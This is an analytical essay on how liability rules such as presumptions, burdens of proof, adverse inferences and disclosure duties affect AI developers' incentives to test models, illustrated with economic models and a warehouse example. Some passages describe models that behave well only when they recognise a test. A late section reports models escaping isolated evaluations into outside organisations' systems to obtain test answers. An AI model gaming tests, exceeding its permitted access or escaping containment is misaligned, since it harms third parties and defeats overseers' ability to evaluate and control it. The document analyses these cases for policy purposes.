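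These results depend on Shavell's assumptions that companies care only about average costs, that courts cost nothing to run, that sellers face strong competition and that judges can easily tell whether someone took due care. The last assumption is the least accurate for frontier AI, where developers themselves often don't say in advance which test result would stop a release. Competition is also limited, so prices may not adjust to risk as Shavell describes.

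He also considered harm to customers. If customers judge the risk correctly, they buy the right amount even under negligence, and if they can observe each seller's safety, market pressure alone is enough. The bakery could hardly judge how often its agent uses stray passwords. The flower wholesaler next door buys nothing from the developer, so it cannot reward a safer one.

### When good testing wins cases

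Under strict liability, q is the same for every developer. Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer can win the case with good test records, so q depends on the developer's testing, and its expected cost becomes x + q(x)H(x).

Suppose a presumption of fault gives claimants a 0.8 chance of collecting, but only a 0.2 chance if the developer can show thorough testing. No testing then costs the developer $80 million, basic testing $50 million and thorough testing $29 million. The developer tests thoroughly and releases the model, which is worth $40 million. It would have withheld the model if claimants had a 0.8 chance of collecting regardless of testing. This is the best case for presumptions, and it requires courts to treat careful and careless developers very differently.

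The same reward also encourages developers to imitate thorough testing. Suppose that basic testing plus $2 million of well-written documentation lowers the chance of paying to 0.3. This costs the developer $27 million in all, compared with $29 million for thorough testing. The developer therefore chooses the documentation, and the expected harm is $50 million instead of $20 million.

Courts can also reward real testing that does little to reduce harm. Suppose a developer spends $25 million on tests that its model can recognise as tests. The tests might reduce the expected harm only from $50 million to $45 million. The total cost to society would then be $70 million, compared with $60 million for basic testing. But if the effort impresses the court and the chance of paying still falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the developer's own cost falls from $50 million to $34 million, so it will run the tests.

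### Who has the evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treated the burden of proof mainly as a way to save on legal costs. Someone has to bring the evidence to court, and it is cheaper if only one side has to. In their model the claimant should bear the burden if

(chance the allegation is true) × (claimant's cost of proving it)

is less than

(chance it is false) × (defendant's cost of disproving it).

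In their illustration, people comply with the law 90% of the time and evidence costs claimants 50% more than it costs defendants. The burden of proof should then stay with the claimant unless the accident is more than six times as likely when people are careless as when they are careful. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might meet that threshold, but an AI agent switching off the wrong machine might not if careful developers' agents also do this.

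But the cost gap could be much larger for AI. With the same 90% compliance, cost alone would justify moving the burden to the developer if proof costs the claimant more than nine times what it costs the developer. That seems quite possible when the wholesaler's expert would have to run the model tens of thousands of times to learn something the developer could look up.

Hay and Spier's appendix casts more doubt on whether a presumption will increase testing. They assume that both sides know what the evidence shows, that it settles whether the defendant took care, that presenting it costs less than the loss at stake, and that the legal standard requires only precautions worth their cost. Under these assumptions, a careless developer loses and a careful one wins regardless of who bears the burden of proof, so developers have sufficient incentive to take care with or without a presumption.

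Suppose the standard is thorough testing, and proving that it met the standard costs the developer 30 cents for each dollar of harm. Basic testing costs the developer $60 million whoever bears the burden of proof. Thorough testing costs it $25 million if the claimant bears the burden and $31 million if the developer does, because the developer then has to defend itself after the accidents that still happen. The developer therefore tests thoroughly in both cases, and in this model the presumption only adds $6 million to its costs.

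A presumption can increase testing only where these assumptions fail. They fail for the wholesaler because it doesn't know what the developer's records contain and may never see them.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, model lawsuits in which both sides can present the basic facts, but each has only some chance of being able to produce further, more telling evidence. Either side can withhold evidence but not forge it. The harm is also hard to verify, so a careful defendant may still be sued and lose.

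They measure deterrence as the difference between a careless party's chance of paying and a careful party's. Someone takes care if it costs less than that difference multiplied by the loss. The probabilities in their worked example imply these figures:

| Chance of having the second file | Who bears the burden | Careless party pays | Careful party pays | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
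| Claimant 80%, defendant 60% | Claimant | 36.8% | 16.0% | 20.8 points |
| Claimant 80%, defendant 60% | Defendant | 47.8% | 31.6% | 16.2 points |
| Claimant 60%, defendant 80% | Claimant | 27.6% | 12.0% | 15.6 points |
| Claimant 60%, defendant 80% | Defendant | 46.9% | 25.8% | 21.1 points |

Moving the burden of proof to defendants makes both careful and careless ones more likely to pay, but it doesn't always make them more careful. If the claimant is more likely to have the file, the gap between a careless and a careful defendant's chance of paying falls from 20.8 to 16.2 percentage points, because too many careful defendants can't prove they were careful. If the defendant is more likely to have it, the gap rises from 15.6 to 21.1 points. For a $100 million loss, this raises the most such a defendant would spend on care from $15.6 million to $21.1 million.

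For AI, this supports a presumption about matters on which the developer has better records, such as what it tested and what it found. The case for a presumption about what happened in the warehouse is weaker, because the bakery may hold the agent's logs and the landlord may hold the control system's. If disclosure orders give claimants nearly everything the developer has, there is also much less reason to shift the burden. The better the EU's disclosure rules work, the less its presumptions should matter.

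Demougin and Fluet also explain why a statute might be needed even though judges could in principle work out the right inference themselves. If courts never find a developer liable on the basic facts alone, the wholesaler won't sue without the second file. If it did sue, the developer would have no reason to bring costly evidence in its own favour, so the court could infer nothing from the developer's silence. If courts do expect an answer, a developer with good test results will produce them, so silence suggests that a developer has none. Either practice can sustain itself, but a rule that assigns the burden can move everyone from the worse practice to the better one.

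As an alternative, they propose that judges tell the parties during the case how the evidence looks so far, which can achieve the same result without a general presumption. German judges already do this.

Not everyone agrees that the better-informed side should bear the burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that the incentive to take care is greatest when the burden falls on the party whose conduct is not in dispute, which in a dispute over testing is the claimant. In a model that allows for moral and social motives, Deffains and Fluet (2012) concluded that claimants should have to prove negligence when suits are rare, and defendants should have to prove due care when suits are frequent. By that rule, a presumption might be justified for a consumer assistant that produces thousands of claims, but not for a specialised model that leads to one lawsuit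 every few years.

The amount of proof a claimant needs also matters. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the "more likely than not" standard, combined with common-law rules of evidence, may give the strongest incentive to behave well, and that civil-law countries may set a higher standard because they are more concerned about mistaken verdicts. If the lower standard does give a stronger incentive, the EU's excessive-difficulty rule, which lowers the standard for some claimants in Germany, could increase testing there.

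### The price of a defence

In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) also accounted for what the two sides spend in court. They concluded that the best presumption depends on how much society values care, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily careful people can defend themselves than careless ones.

Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, worked through a version in which the claimant presents evidence first. An employer hires a worker, cannot see how hard the worker tries, and may sue if the project goes badly. If the employer presents an amount of evidence C and the worker an amount D, the employer's chance of winning is

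C / (C + bD).

The number b represents the presumption as the weight the court gives the defendant's evidence. If both sides present the same amount of evidence, the claimant wins half the time when b is 1 and 80% of the time when b is 0.25. When b is 0, the court gives the defendant's evidence no weight, which amounts to strict liability.

If damages are large enough compared with the cost of suing and the effort of working hard, the outcome depends on the presumption. When it strongly favours the employer, who is the claimant, the employer always sues after a bad result and the worker always makes an effort. When it strongly favours the worker, the employer never sues and the worker makes no effort. In between, employers sometimes sue and workers sometimes shirk, and workers shirk more as the presumption shifts in their favour.

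In that middle range, helping defendants can also lead to more lawsuits, if effort has a large enough effect on results. Employers know that more workers are shirking, so suing after a failure looks more worthwhile. Critics of presumptions for claimants often warn of a flood of litigation, and it is not obvious that they are right. (Once the presumption is strong enough, though, every bad result brings a suit.)

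The model also shows why small claims put so little pressure on developers. Suppose the couple whose $5,000 of wedding flowers died in the cold room must pay $2,000 to file, and a unit of evidence costs them as much as it costs a careless developer. Even if they were sure the developer had been careless, suing would pay only if the court gave the developer's evidence less than about five-eighths of the weight it gave theirs, so it would not pay in a neutral court, which weighs both sides' evidence equally.

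This model depends on evidence costing careless defendants more than careful ones. Bernardo and Talley reason that someone who shirked has to search harder for helpful evidence, coach witnesses or even pay for lies. If evidence cost both kinds of defendant the same, they would lose equally often. If each unit costs the careless defendant four times as much, that defendant loses exactly twice as often, as long as both put up a defence.

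For AI, the cost gap depends heavily on what the court presumes. If the court presumes a defect, the developer can run 50,000 simulated office tasks after the wholesaler sues, because it still has the model. These tests are as good as pre-release tests at showing how the model behaves, so a developer that skipped testing can get the same evidence for the same price. It loses more often only if its model is worse. If the court presumes fault, the date of the tests matters, and a careless developer can't go back and run them earlier. A presumption of fault should therefore do more to encourage testing before release, provided that courts check when the developer ran the tests and what it did with the results.

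Unlike the wholesaler, an employer has a contract with the worker and knows what the project was supposed to achieve. The model also fixes the damages in advance and allows only high or low effort, whereas a developer can test a great deal for weapons risks and hardly at all for misuse of building controls.

### Uncertain standards

Developers have to choose their tests before any court has said how much testing is enough. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead to too much care as well as too little. They assumed that companies care only about average costs and know roughly how likely courts are to choose each possible standard.

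At the level of testing that is best for society, another $1 million of tests prevents $1 million of harm. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of having to pay for harm. Preventing that $1 million of harm saves it only $300,000, so if this were the only benefit, it would test less. But the extra tests also make a court less likely to find its testing inadequate. If $20 million of expected harm remains and the chance of paying falls by five percentage points, the developer saves another $1 million. It then saves a total of $1.3 million by spending $1 million, so it tests more than is best for society. If the chance falls by only two points, it saves a total of $700,000 and tests too little.

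In the notation used above, a developer at society's best level tests more if

−q′(x)H(x) > 1 − q(x),

where −q′(x) is the fall in the chance of paying for each extra dollar of testing. The left side is what the developer gains from looking better in court. The right side is the share of prevented harm it would not have paid for anyway.

A presumption that raised the chance of paying from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the right side from 0.7 to 0.4. A fall of just over two points per $1 million would then be enough to cause too much testing. This assumes that extra tests still help the developer in court. If the presumption is nearly impossible to rebut, extra tests don't help, and the incentive to test too much disappears.

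Testing is excessive when it costs more than the harm it prevents. Anyone who thinks frontier models could do far more damage than these calculations include will not worry much about excessive testing. For ordinary commercial harm, it is a real drawback, mostly because it would delay releases.

Calfee and Craswell found that the effect also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a developer that tests slightly too little has to pay only for the extra harm this caused, the shortfall costs it very little, and uncertainty about the required level of testing leads only to too little testing. If it has to pay for all the harm, even a small shortfall can be very expensive, so it has a reason to test well beyond the required level.

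When the wholesaler has to prove that a missing test would have saved the flowers, the developer pays only for harm that testing would have prevented. If the court instead presumes this and the developer can't rebut it, the developer also pays for harm that would have happened anyway. The presumption in the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would therefore have pushed developers away from testing too little, and possibly towards testing too much.

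The result also complicates the case for raising damages, a familiar alternative to presumptions. If claimants collect a quarter of the time whatever the developer does, awarding four times the harm restores the right incentive. Calfee and Craswell show that the multiplier should be lower, and sometimes less than one, if better testing also improves the developer's chances in court and the developer pays for all the harm when it loses. A legislature that introduced both a strong presumption and punitive damages could easily give developers too much incentive to test.

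### Other ways in which AI differs from the models

Unlike the developer in the numerical example, real developers don't know how much harm will remain after each level of testing. They can estimate how often a model misuses passwords in a simulated office, but it is much harder to estimate how many real offices will give it access to passwords or what damage it will do by misusing them. If a developer thinks that thorough testing would prevent $10 million of harm when the true figure is $30 million, it will not do the tests even at q = 1.

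In most of these models, only the defendant can prevent the accident. In the warehouse, however, the landlord could have cancelled the old password, and the bakery could have given the agent clearer limits. Shavell proved that when injurers and victims both affect the risk, no liability rule based on their care and the harm leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so. A presumption against the developer could improve its testing but still leave its customers careless with the permissions they give to agents.

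The models also generally assume that a defendant who loses pays full damages, which a developer may be unable to do after a very large accident. Even after a small accident, the law doesn't make the defendant pay for all of the harm. If a rule covers only half the losses, a developer certain to lose every case pays the same on average as one with an even chance of paying for everything.

A more basic problem is that Demougin and Fluet assume the two sides get their evidence by chance. They leave for later work the case in which the sides have to invest in finding it. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024) include that investment in *Presumption of Negligence*. They analyse how presumptions affect care, the level of activity and spending on evidence technology, and they propose the idea of a "best discovery-bearer" to help decide where a presumption should fall.

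For an AI developer, evidence technology would include logs of what agents do, stored copies of old model versions and the software that runs the tests. A presumption gives the developer a reason to pay for these if it expects them to help its defence. But a test is both a precaution and a source of evidence, and the developer has to decide whether to run it before knowing which side the result will favour. If it expects the result to help claimants more than the defence, it may prefer not to run the test.

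## Test results as evidence, and the incentive not to look for risks

Suppose a developer's tests showed its model using stray passwords in 40 of 1,000 simulated office tasks, and retraining brought that down to 3. The retraining would make the flower wholesaler safer. But if the flowers died anyway, the wholesaler's lawyer could show that the developer knew about the remaining 3 cases and still released the model. If the developer had never run the test, its model would be more dangerous, but the lawyer would have no test results to use against it.

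The three levels of testing from the previous section show how much this can matter. Let the claimants' chance of collecting damages depend on whether test records exist (all figures are in millions of dollars):

| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Developer's total: 20% without records, 60% with them | Developer's total: 80% without records, 60% with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
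| Basic | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Thorough | 25 | 20 | 37 | 37 |

If claimants collect 20% of the time when there are no records and 60% when there are, the developer does not test. Without testing, it expects to pay $20 million in damages. Thorough testing costs $25 million, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it brought complete immunity. If missing records raise the claimants' chance to 80%, thorough testing is the cheapest choice, and any chance above 37% is enough.

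These figures are based on the assumption that every record is equally damaging. In practice, a developer can win a case with a record of good results, so it has little reason to avoid tests that it expects its model to pass. It has the most reason to avoid tests that are likely to find a problem, which are usually the ones most worth running.

### What the developer knew and what it should have known

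Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied when liability leads people to find out how dangerous an activity is before they choose their precautions. Under strict liability, they investigate whenever it is worthwhile, because they pay for the harm and so gain whatever the information saves. Under negligence, whether they investigate depends on how courts treat someone who didn't.

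Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden tendency that would cause $60 million of harm. A $2 million test would certainly reveal the tendency, and fixing it would cost $10 million. Without the test, the fix isn't worth making, because it costs more than the expected harm of $6 million. With the test, the developer makes the fix only if the model needs it, so the expected cost of testing and fixing is $3 million, and society is better off than without the test.

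Under strict liability, a developer that is certain to pay for harm expects to pay $6 million if it skips the test and $3 million if it runs it, so it tests. Under negligence, a court might judge the developer only by what it knew. A developer that skipped the test would then not be negligent, because the fix cost too much given what it knew. It would pay nothing, while testing would cost it $3 million on average, so it doesn't test. If the court instead asks what the developer should have known, skipping a $2 million test was itself careless, and the developer expects to pay $6 million unless it tests.

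Lawyers call this second standard constructive knowledge. It is the most direct remedy for deliberate ignorance, but it still depends on claimants collecting damages. If they collect less than half the time, the developer in the example saves money by skipping the test, whichever standard the court applies.

It is also hard for judges to apply, because they have to decide which of thousands of possible tests a careful developer would have run and what those tests would have found. A test for stray passwords will look more obvious after the flowers have died than it did before. Errors in the other direction are possible too, because a model that recognises tests might have passed this one.

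### Untested chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that for decades American courts had given chemical manufacturers a perverse incentive not to research the toxicity of their products. There was no toxicity research on more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. People with cancer could not sue without research linking the chemical to their disease, and the manufacturer was best able to do it. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, since neither claimants nor government programmes were likely to fill the gap. If it did the research and found a danger, claimants could use the results against it. Even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it from liability.

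American law did contain a duty to test. In *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court applied a strong form of constructive knowledge: it treated manufacturers as having an expert's knowledge of their products and said that they must test them. On Wagner's account, this duty didn't help much, because claimants had to prove that the product caused their illness before they could argue about what the manufacturer should have known. This is perhaps the best argument for a presumption of causation against a company that skipped basic tests.

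There is stronger evidence that the gap existed than that liability rules caused it. Wagner held the law only partly responsible, alongside market and regulatory failures, and noted that nobody seemed to have measured how liability affects testing for hidden harms. Two of the article's examples, tobacco and asbestos, also don't clearly show a failure to do research, because companies in both industries had damaging research and concealed it.

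Testing can answer more of the open questions about an AI model than about a chemical. Wagner separated ignorance that more testing would cure from questions that experiments can't answer, and illustrated the second kind with a calculation by the law professor Thomas McGarity. To be 95% confident that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Nobody runs such experiments. Three million runs of an AI model would be expensive, but a frontier developer could do them, so a larger share of what it doesn't know is something it has chosen not to find out.

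The incentive to stay ignorant is also weaker for some AI harms. Wagner made an exception for injuries that appear immediately, because their cause is much easier to establish. The cooling unit's control system recorded the shutdown, so the wholesaler can link the agent to the dead flowers without the developer's research. A companion chatbot that slowly worsens some users' depression over several years is much more like a chemical. To prove the cause, the users would need a study comparing them with similar people, and the developer has the data for it.

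### Compulsory disclosure

Requiring companies to publish what they find can reduce how much they look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared companies that must disclose what they learn about a product's risks with companies that may stay silent. For any given amount of research, customers are better off when disclosure is mandatory. But companies do more research when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold a bad result.

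For instance, a developer can spend $1 million on a test that its model is equally likely to pass or fail. Publishing a pass would bring in $5 million of extra business, and publishing a fail would lose $5 million. If the developer must publish either result, the gain and loss cancel out on average, so it expects to lose the $1 million it spent on the test. If it can withhold a fail, it expects to gain $1.5 million. Withholding a fail protects its business only while customers can't tell a developer with a bad result from one that never ran the test. Once customers assume that a developer that publishes nothing had a bad result, withholding a fail costs it nearly as much as publishing it.

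Polinsky and Shavell found that the same conflict arises under negligence but not under strict liability, where companies pay for the harm anyway and so have no reason to hide the risk. Under the EU's product liability rules, a company is still liable only if its product is defective, so a developer that could be ordered to disclose its test results under Article 9 has some reason not to run tests that might produce bad ones.

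### The worry about AI developers

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) raised this concern about AI early on, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They found that liability for defamation, speech that helps someone commit a crime, and speech that leads to a death often depends on the speaker's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure can win a defamation case only by showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Developers might therefore try to avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

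Henderson and colleagues also applied this argument to correcting models. A developer that notices a false statement and trains the model to stop making it reduces the harm, but the training data may then be evidence that the developer knew about the problem. They thought the law might inadvertently discourage such corrections. They accepted that developers would still have some reason to make them, because doing so could count as reasonable care in a negligence case.

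Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid the truth much like people who know it. The US Supreme Court defined it narrowly in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), requiring that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that cancelled a test for stray passwords after a pilot went badly might meet that description, but one that never thought about passwords, or simply ran out of time before the launch, would not.

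Henderson and colleagues wanted to drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation and ask whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce the risk. An objective standard like this removes the direct reward for ignorance, as does product liability. But claimants can still use the developer's tests as evidence of a defect, so the developer can still gain by not testing.

Later proposals try to make the developer's knowledge matter less. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests judging developers by what experts can observe about the system, using its safety architecture as a proxy for the care they took. A developer would gain little by staying ignorant, because experts could examine the system whether or not anyone had tested it first. However, a court could see that the model had a filter against unauthorised access without learning whether anyone had checked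 that the filter worked.

In *We should push for no fault liability*, an online discussion prompted by the Hugging Face attack, one contributor favoured strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for the highest-risk uses because arguments about an AI system's intent would be a mess. Another thought negligence was the right framework and would make OpenAI pay anyway. Shavell's result supports strict liability on the narrow question of testing, because a court doesn't have to work out what the developer should have investigated, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

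### Assuming the worst about missing evidence

An adverse inference lets a court assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. An English court drew one as early as 1722, in *Armory v Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the best quality unless he did.

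Unlike the goldsmith, who had the stones, a developer that never tested its model has nothing to produce. Ordinary adverse inferences therefore do more to stop companies from hiding tests than to make them run any. They are also limited when records have been lost. In US federal courts, a duty to preserve records usually begins only when a party can foresee a lawsuit, and since 2015 judges have been able to draw this inference from lost electronic records only if the party meant to keep them from the other side. A developer that routinely deletes test logs after 90 days can credibly argue that it had no such intent.

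After the Hugging Face attack, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve related documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Such a request protects only records that still exist when it arrives. To protect records that might be discarded before then, a legislature has to require developers to keep them before anyone has been hurt.

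Record-keeping duties have weaknesses too. Staff who know that a claimant may read their notes write fewer of them and discuss the worst results by phone. Their fear is justified, since lawyers suing over chatbots already rely on companies' internal documents. But the missing notes harm safety, because engineers need frank accounts of what went wrong. A developer can also comply by storing millions of transcripts that nobody reads.

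A court could instead order the missing research. Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that companies should have to disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. The article builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's proposed "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a defendant pay for research into the harm it may have caused.

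Court-ordered testing after an incident would suit AI better than chemicals, because an expert can test a stored copy of a model in days, while cancers can take decades to appear. If developers expected courts to order such tests after any serious incident, they would gain very little by avoiding tests before release, since the results would come out anyway. Someone independent would have to run the tests, and the developer would have to keep the old version of the model. The tests would show how the model behaves, but not whether the developer had been careful. This remedy also begins only after the harm and would not help victims who never sue.

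### Privilege for internal reviews

Privilege, by contrast, makes test records less dangerous to the company that creates them, because it lets a party withhold certain material from the other side. American law protects confidential communications between companies and their lawyers about legal advice and, to a lesser degree, material prepared for litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide an ordinary safety test by copying a lawyer on the results.

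A few courts have let organisations withhold internal reviews from claimants. In *Bredice v Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death, because doctors would not criticise each other's work frankly if the minutes could end up in court. Most other courts have been reluctant to extend this protection to companies generally. US evidence law also generally prevents claimants from using a fix made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, since companies might otherwise put off fixing things. Courts mostly don't apply that rule to the investigation that led to the fix.

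Privilege by itself achieves little under the earlier figures. If it brings the claimants' chance of collecting back to 20% whether or not the developer tests, the developer's total costs are 20 with no testing, 20 with basic testing and 29 with thorough testing, so it has no financial reason to test. If claimants can collect 80% of the time without seeing any test results, perhaps because of a strong presumption, the developer tests thoroughly, as in the previous section.

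So privilege is useful only alongside a rule that lets claimants win without the developer's records. Even then, a developer would often want to give up the privilege, because good results are its best defence, and courts don't normally let a party reveal the helpful parts of a privileged review and withhold the rest. Frontier developers also publish many of their results in system cards, and privilege can't keep those results confidential.

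### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 an advocacy group published a draft law for US states to adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers, and it doesn't limit claims to private individuals, so the flower wholesaler could use it. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would have to consider the human controls over it, the developer's safety and security procedures, and whether testing before deployment was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The bill lists six aspects of testing:

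| What the court considers | What the wholesaler's lawyer might ask |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluations of the model's capacity to cause death, serious injury, large-scale property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Very little, since $200,000 of flowers is hardly large-scale damage |
| Adversarial testing by people with enough independence, expertise, time and access | Did anyone try to get the model to exceed its permissions? |
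| Safety tests for high-risk areas of foreseeable use, including autonomous action | Did the developer test the model as an office agent that works unsupervised? |
| Tests of human control under realistic conditions | Could the bakery have noticed and stopped the shutdown at a weekend? |
| Records of methods, results and decisions to release despite identified risks | Who approved the release with 3 failures per 1,000 tasks? |
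| Repeat tests after a material gain in capability, fine-tuning or a change in deployment | Did the developer test the version that the bakery used? |

None of this is a presumption, so the wholesaler would still have to prove the defect, and a court could decide that an untested model was safe enough. The developer bears the burden of proof only if it argues that someone else caused the harm by substantially altering the model. But the bill makes the developer's diligence part of deciding whether the model was defective. The developer could defend its model partly by showing how well it tested before release, so tests it ran after the wholesaler sued would help its defense less.

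The bill also applies a constructive knowledge standard, so a model can be defective because the developer failed to warn about a risk it "knew or should have known" about. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer from liability if its testing fell short of the listed practices.

Developers would have to keep records of these matters for at least six years after a model's deployment or release. The records include test results from before and after deployment, logs of the model's behaviour, and incident reports. If a developer fails to produce them, the court "may draw an adverse inference" on any factor to which they are relevant.

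This goes further than the ordinary inference because the records must be sufficient to establish what testing the developer did. A developer that ran no tests might argue that it cannot preserve records that never existed. Winning that argument would help it little, because it would have admitted that there was no testing for the court to find reasonable. The Future of Life Institute has thereby closed much of the gap that Article 9 leaves open.

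The weak point is the word "may", which leaves the inference to the judge. In the example at the start of this section, missing records change the developer's decision only if they raise the claimants' chance of collecting from 20% to more than 37%. An inference on one factor out of many might not raise it that far, and developers won't know until courts have decided some cases. Six years may also be too short for slow harms. If a user's illness appears in the seventh year, the developer could already have lawfully deleted all the records.

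A developer's written decision to release a model despite identified risks is its most valuable record for safety, but also the one that creates the most legal risk for the company. No frontier model is free of known faults, so an honest developer will produce such a document at every launch. The bill doesn't guarantee that a sensible, properly recorded decision will protect the developer. Wagner made the same complaint about chemicals. A developer's lawyers would probably respond by making the document as bland as possible.

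The bill would take effect 90 days after enactment and would cover harm that occurs after that, including harm from models already in use. Developers can no longer test those models before release. The new rules could prompt them to run new tests or withdraw a model, but would mostly change who pays for the harm.

### Harm caused by testing

Tests can also harm outsiders directly. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested for hacking skills in an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI (2026) says it had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according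 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026).

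Product liability law is poorly suited to such cases. The EU directive doesn't cover a prototype that has never left the laboratory, and US product liability law mainly applies to companies that sell or distribute products. Victims would normally have to sue for negligence instead.

They would have an easier time than the flower wholesaler, because no customer had given the model careless instructions and the developer and its partner controlled the whole environment. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the underlying data. A judge could reason the same way about a test that ends up in a stranger's computers. Anthropic also named precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking internet connections before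 the tests and monitoring the logs during them. A claimant's lawyer could base much of a negligence case on that list.

Anthropic's review of its logs illustrates how liability can discourage developers from looking for risks, but also that a developer may look anyway. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. If the company had not checked its logs, it would probably never have faced a claim, so if liability were its only concern, it should not have looked. It did look, and it published what it found. Reputation and concern for safety can evidently outweigh the legal risk, but the whole industry was under scrutiny that week, and it is harder to say whether a developer would do the same under less scrutiny.

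On October 9, the Trump administration's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies here too. A developer that has to report whatever it finds in old logs has less reason to read them, unless it also has a duty to read them.

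Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. That would give developers a strong reason to spend on containment, but it would also make testing more expensive.

In the previous section's example, when claimants collect 80% of the time for harm after release, thorough testing costs the developer $9 million less in total than basic testing and leaves society $15 million better off. Now suppose that thorough testing is expected to harm outsiders, who always collect. If that expected harm exceeds $9 million, the developer goes back to basic testing, although society would be better off with thorough testing as long as the harm is below $15 million. Exempting tests from liability would remove this distortion by making outsiders bear the damage. A better solution is to make developers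 as likely to pay for harm after release as for harm during testing.

The model bill might add to the risk, because it favours tests of human control under realistic conditions over tests confined to a laboratory or an isolated environment. Realistic conditions often include real connections, and Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its dangers. A developer sued over an escape would want to tell the court that the law favoured realistic tests. The bill's duty to keep records for six years may not help the victims either, because the period runs from a model's deployment or release, and a prototype that never leaves the laboratory may have neither.

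## The state-of-the-art defence

A developer that has lost on defect and causation can still avoid liability under EU law if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect in time. EU lawyers call this the development risks defence. Americans usually call it the state-of-the-art defence, but "state of the art" has at least three meanings. It can mean custom (what companies in the industry normally do), feasibility (what a company could have built with the technology of the time), or discoverability (what anyone could have found out with the science of the time).

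Take the couple whose $5,000 of wedding flowers died in the warehouse. Suppose the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and every frontier developer, including this one, uses simulated offices that the model can recognise. The developer therefore never saw it use a stray password. The outcome depends on which meaning the court adopts and on what other people knew at the time:

| Meaning | A university had published a way to build unrecognisable tests, but nobody had a workable fix | Nobody could build such a test, but a simple block on stray passwords was available |
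| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom | Not liable | Not liable |
| Feasibility | Not liable | Liable |
| Discoverability | Liable | Not liable |

Custom rarely settles a case, although the table presents each meaning as if it did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs could have picked up weather warnings by radio, but hardly any tug owners supplied receivers. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom should be an even weaker excuse in frontier AI, where a handful of companies set it and all of them would gain from a low standard.

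The Law Commission's terms of reference use the phrase "State of the Art" defence in yet another sense, to mean that a product is not defective just because a later one is safer. This is a rule about what counts as a defect, and the EU directive contains a similar one. The Commission thinks the British version may need amending, since producers can improve software after supplying it.

### What a developer has to prove in the EU

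Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's 2024 directive exempts a company from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the discoverability meaning of "state of the art", and the company bears the burden of proof from the start.

The defence began as a political compromise. In the 1970s the European Commission proposed making producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, while the European Parliament wanted to exempt producers from liability for them. The 1985 directive included the exemption but let each country opt out of it. The textbook example of an undiscoverable defect is thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. It is an awkward example because the manufacturer had not tested the drug on pregnant animals before selling it, and a defect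 can easily seem undiscoverable when nobody has looked for it.

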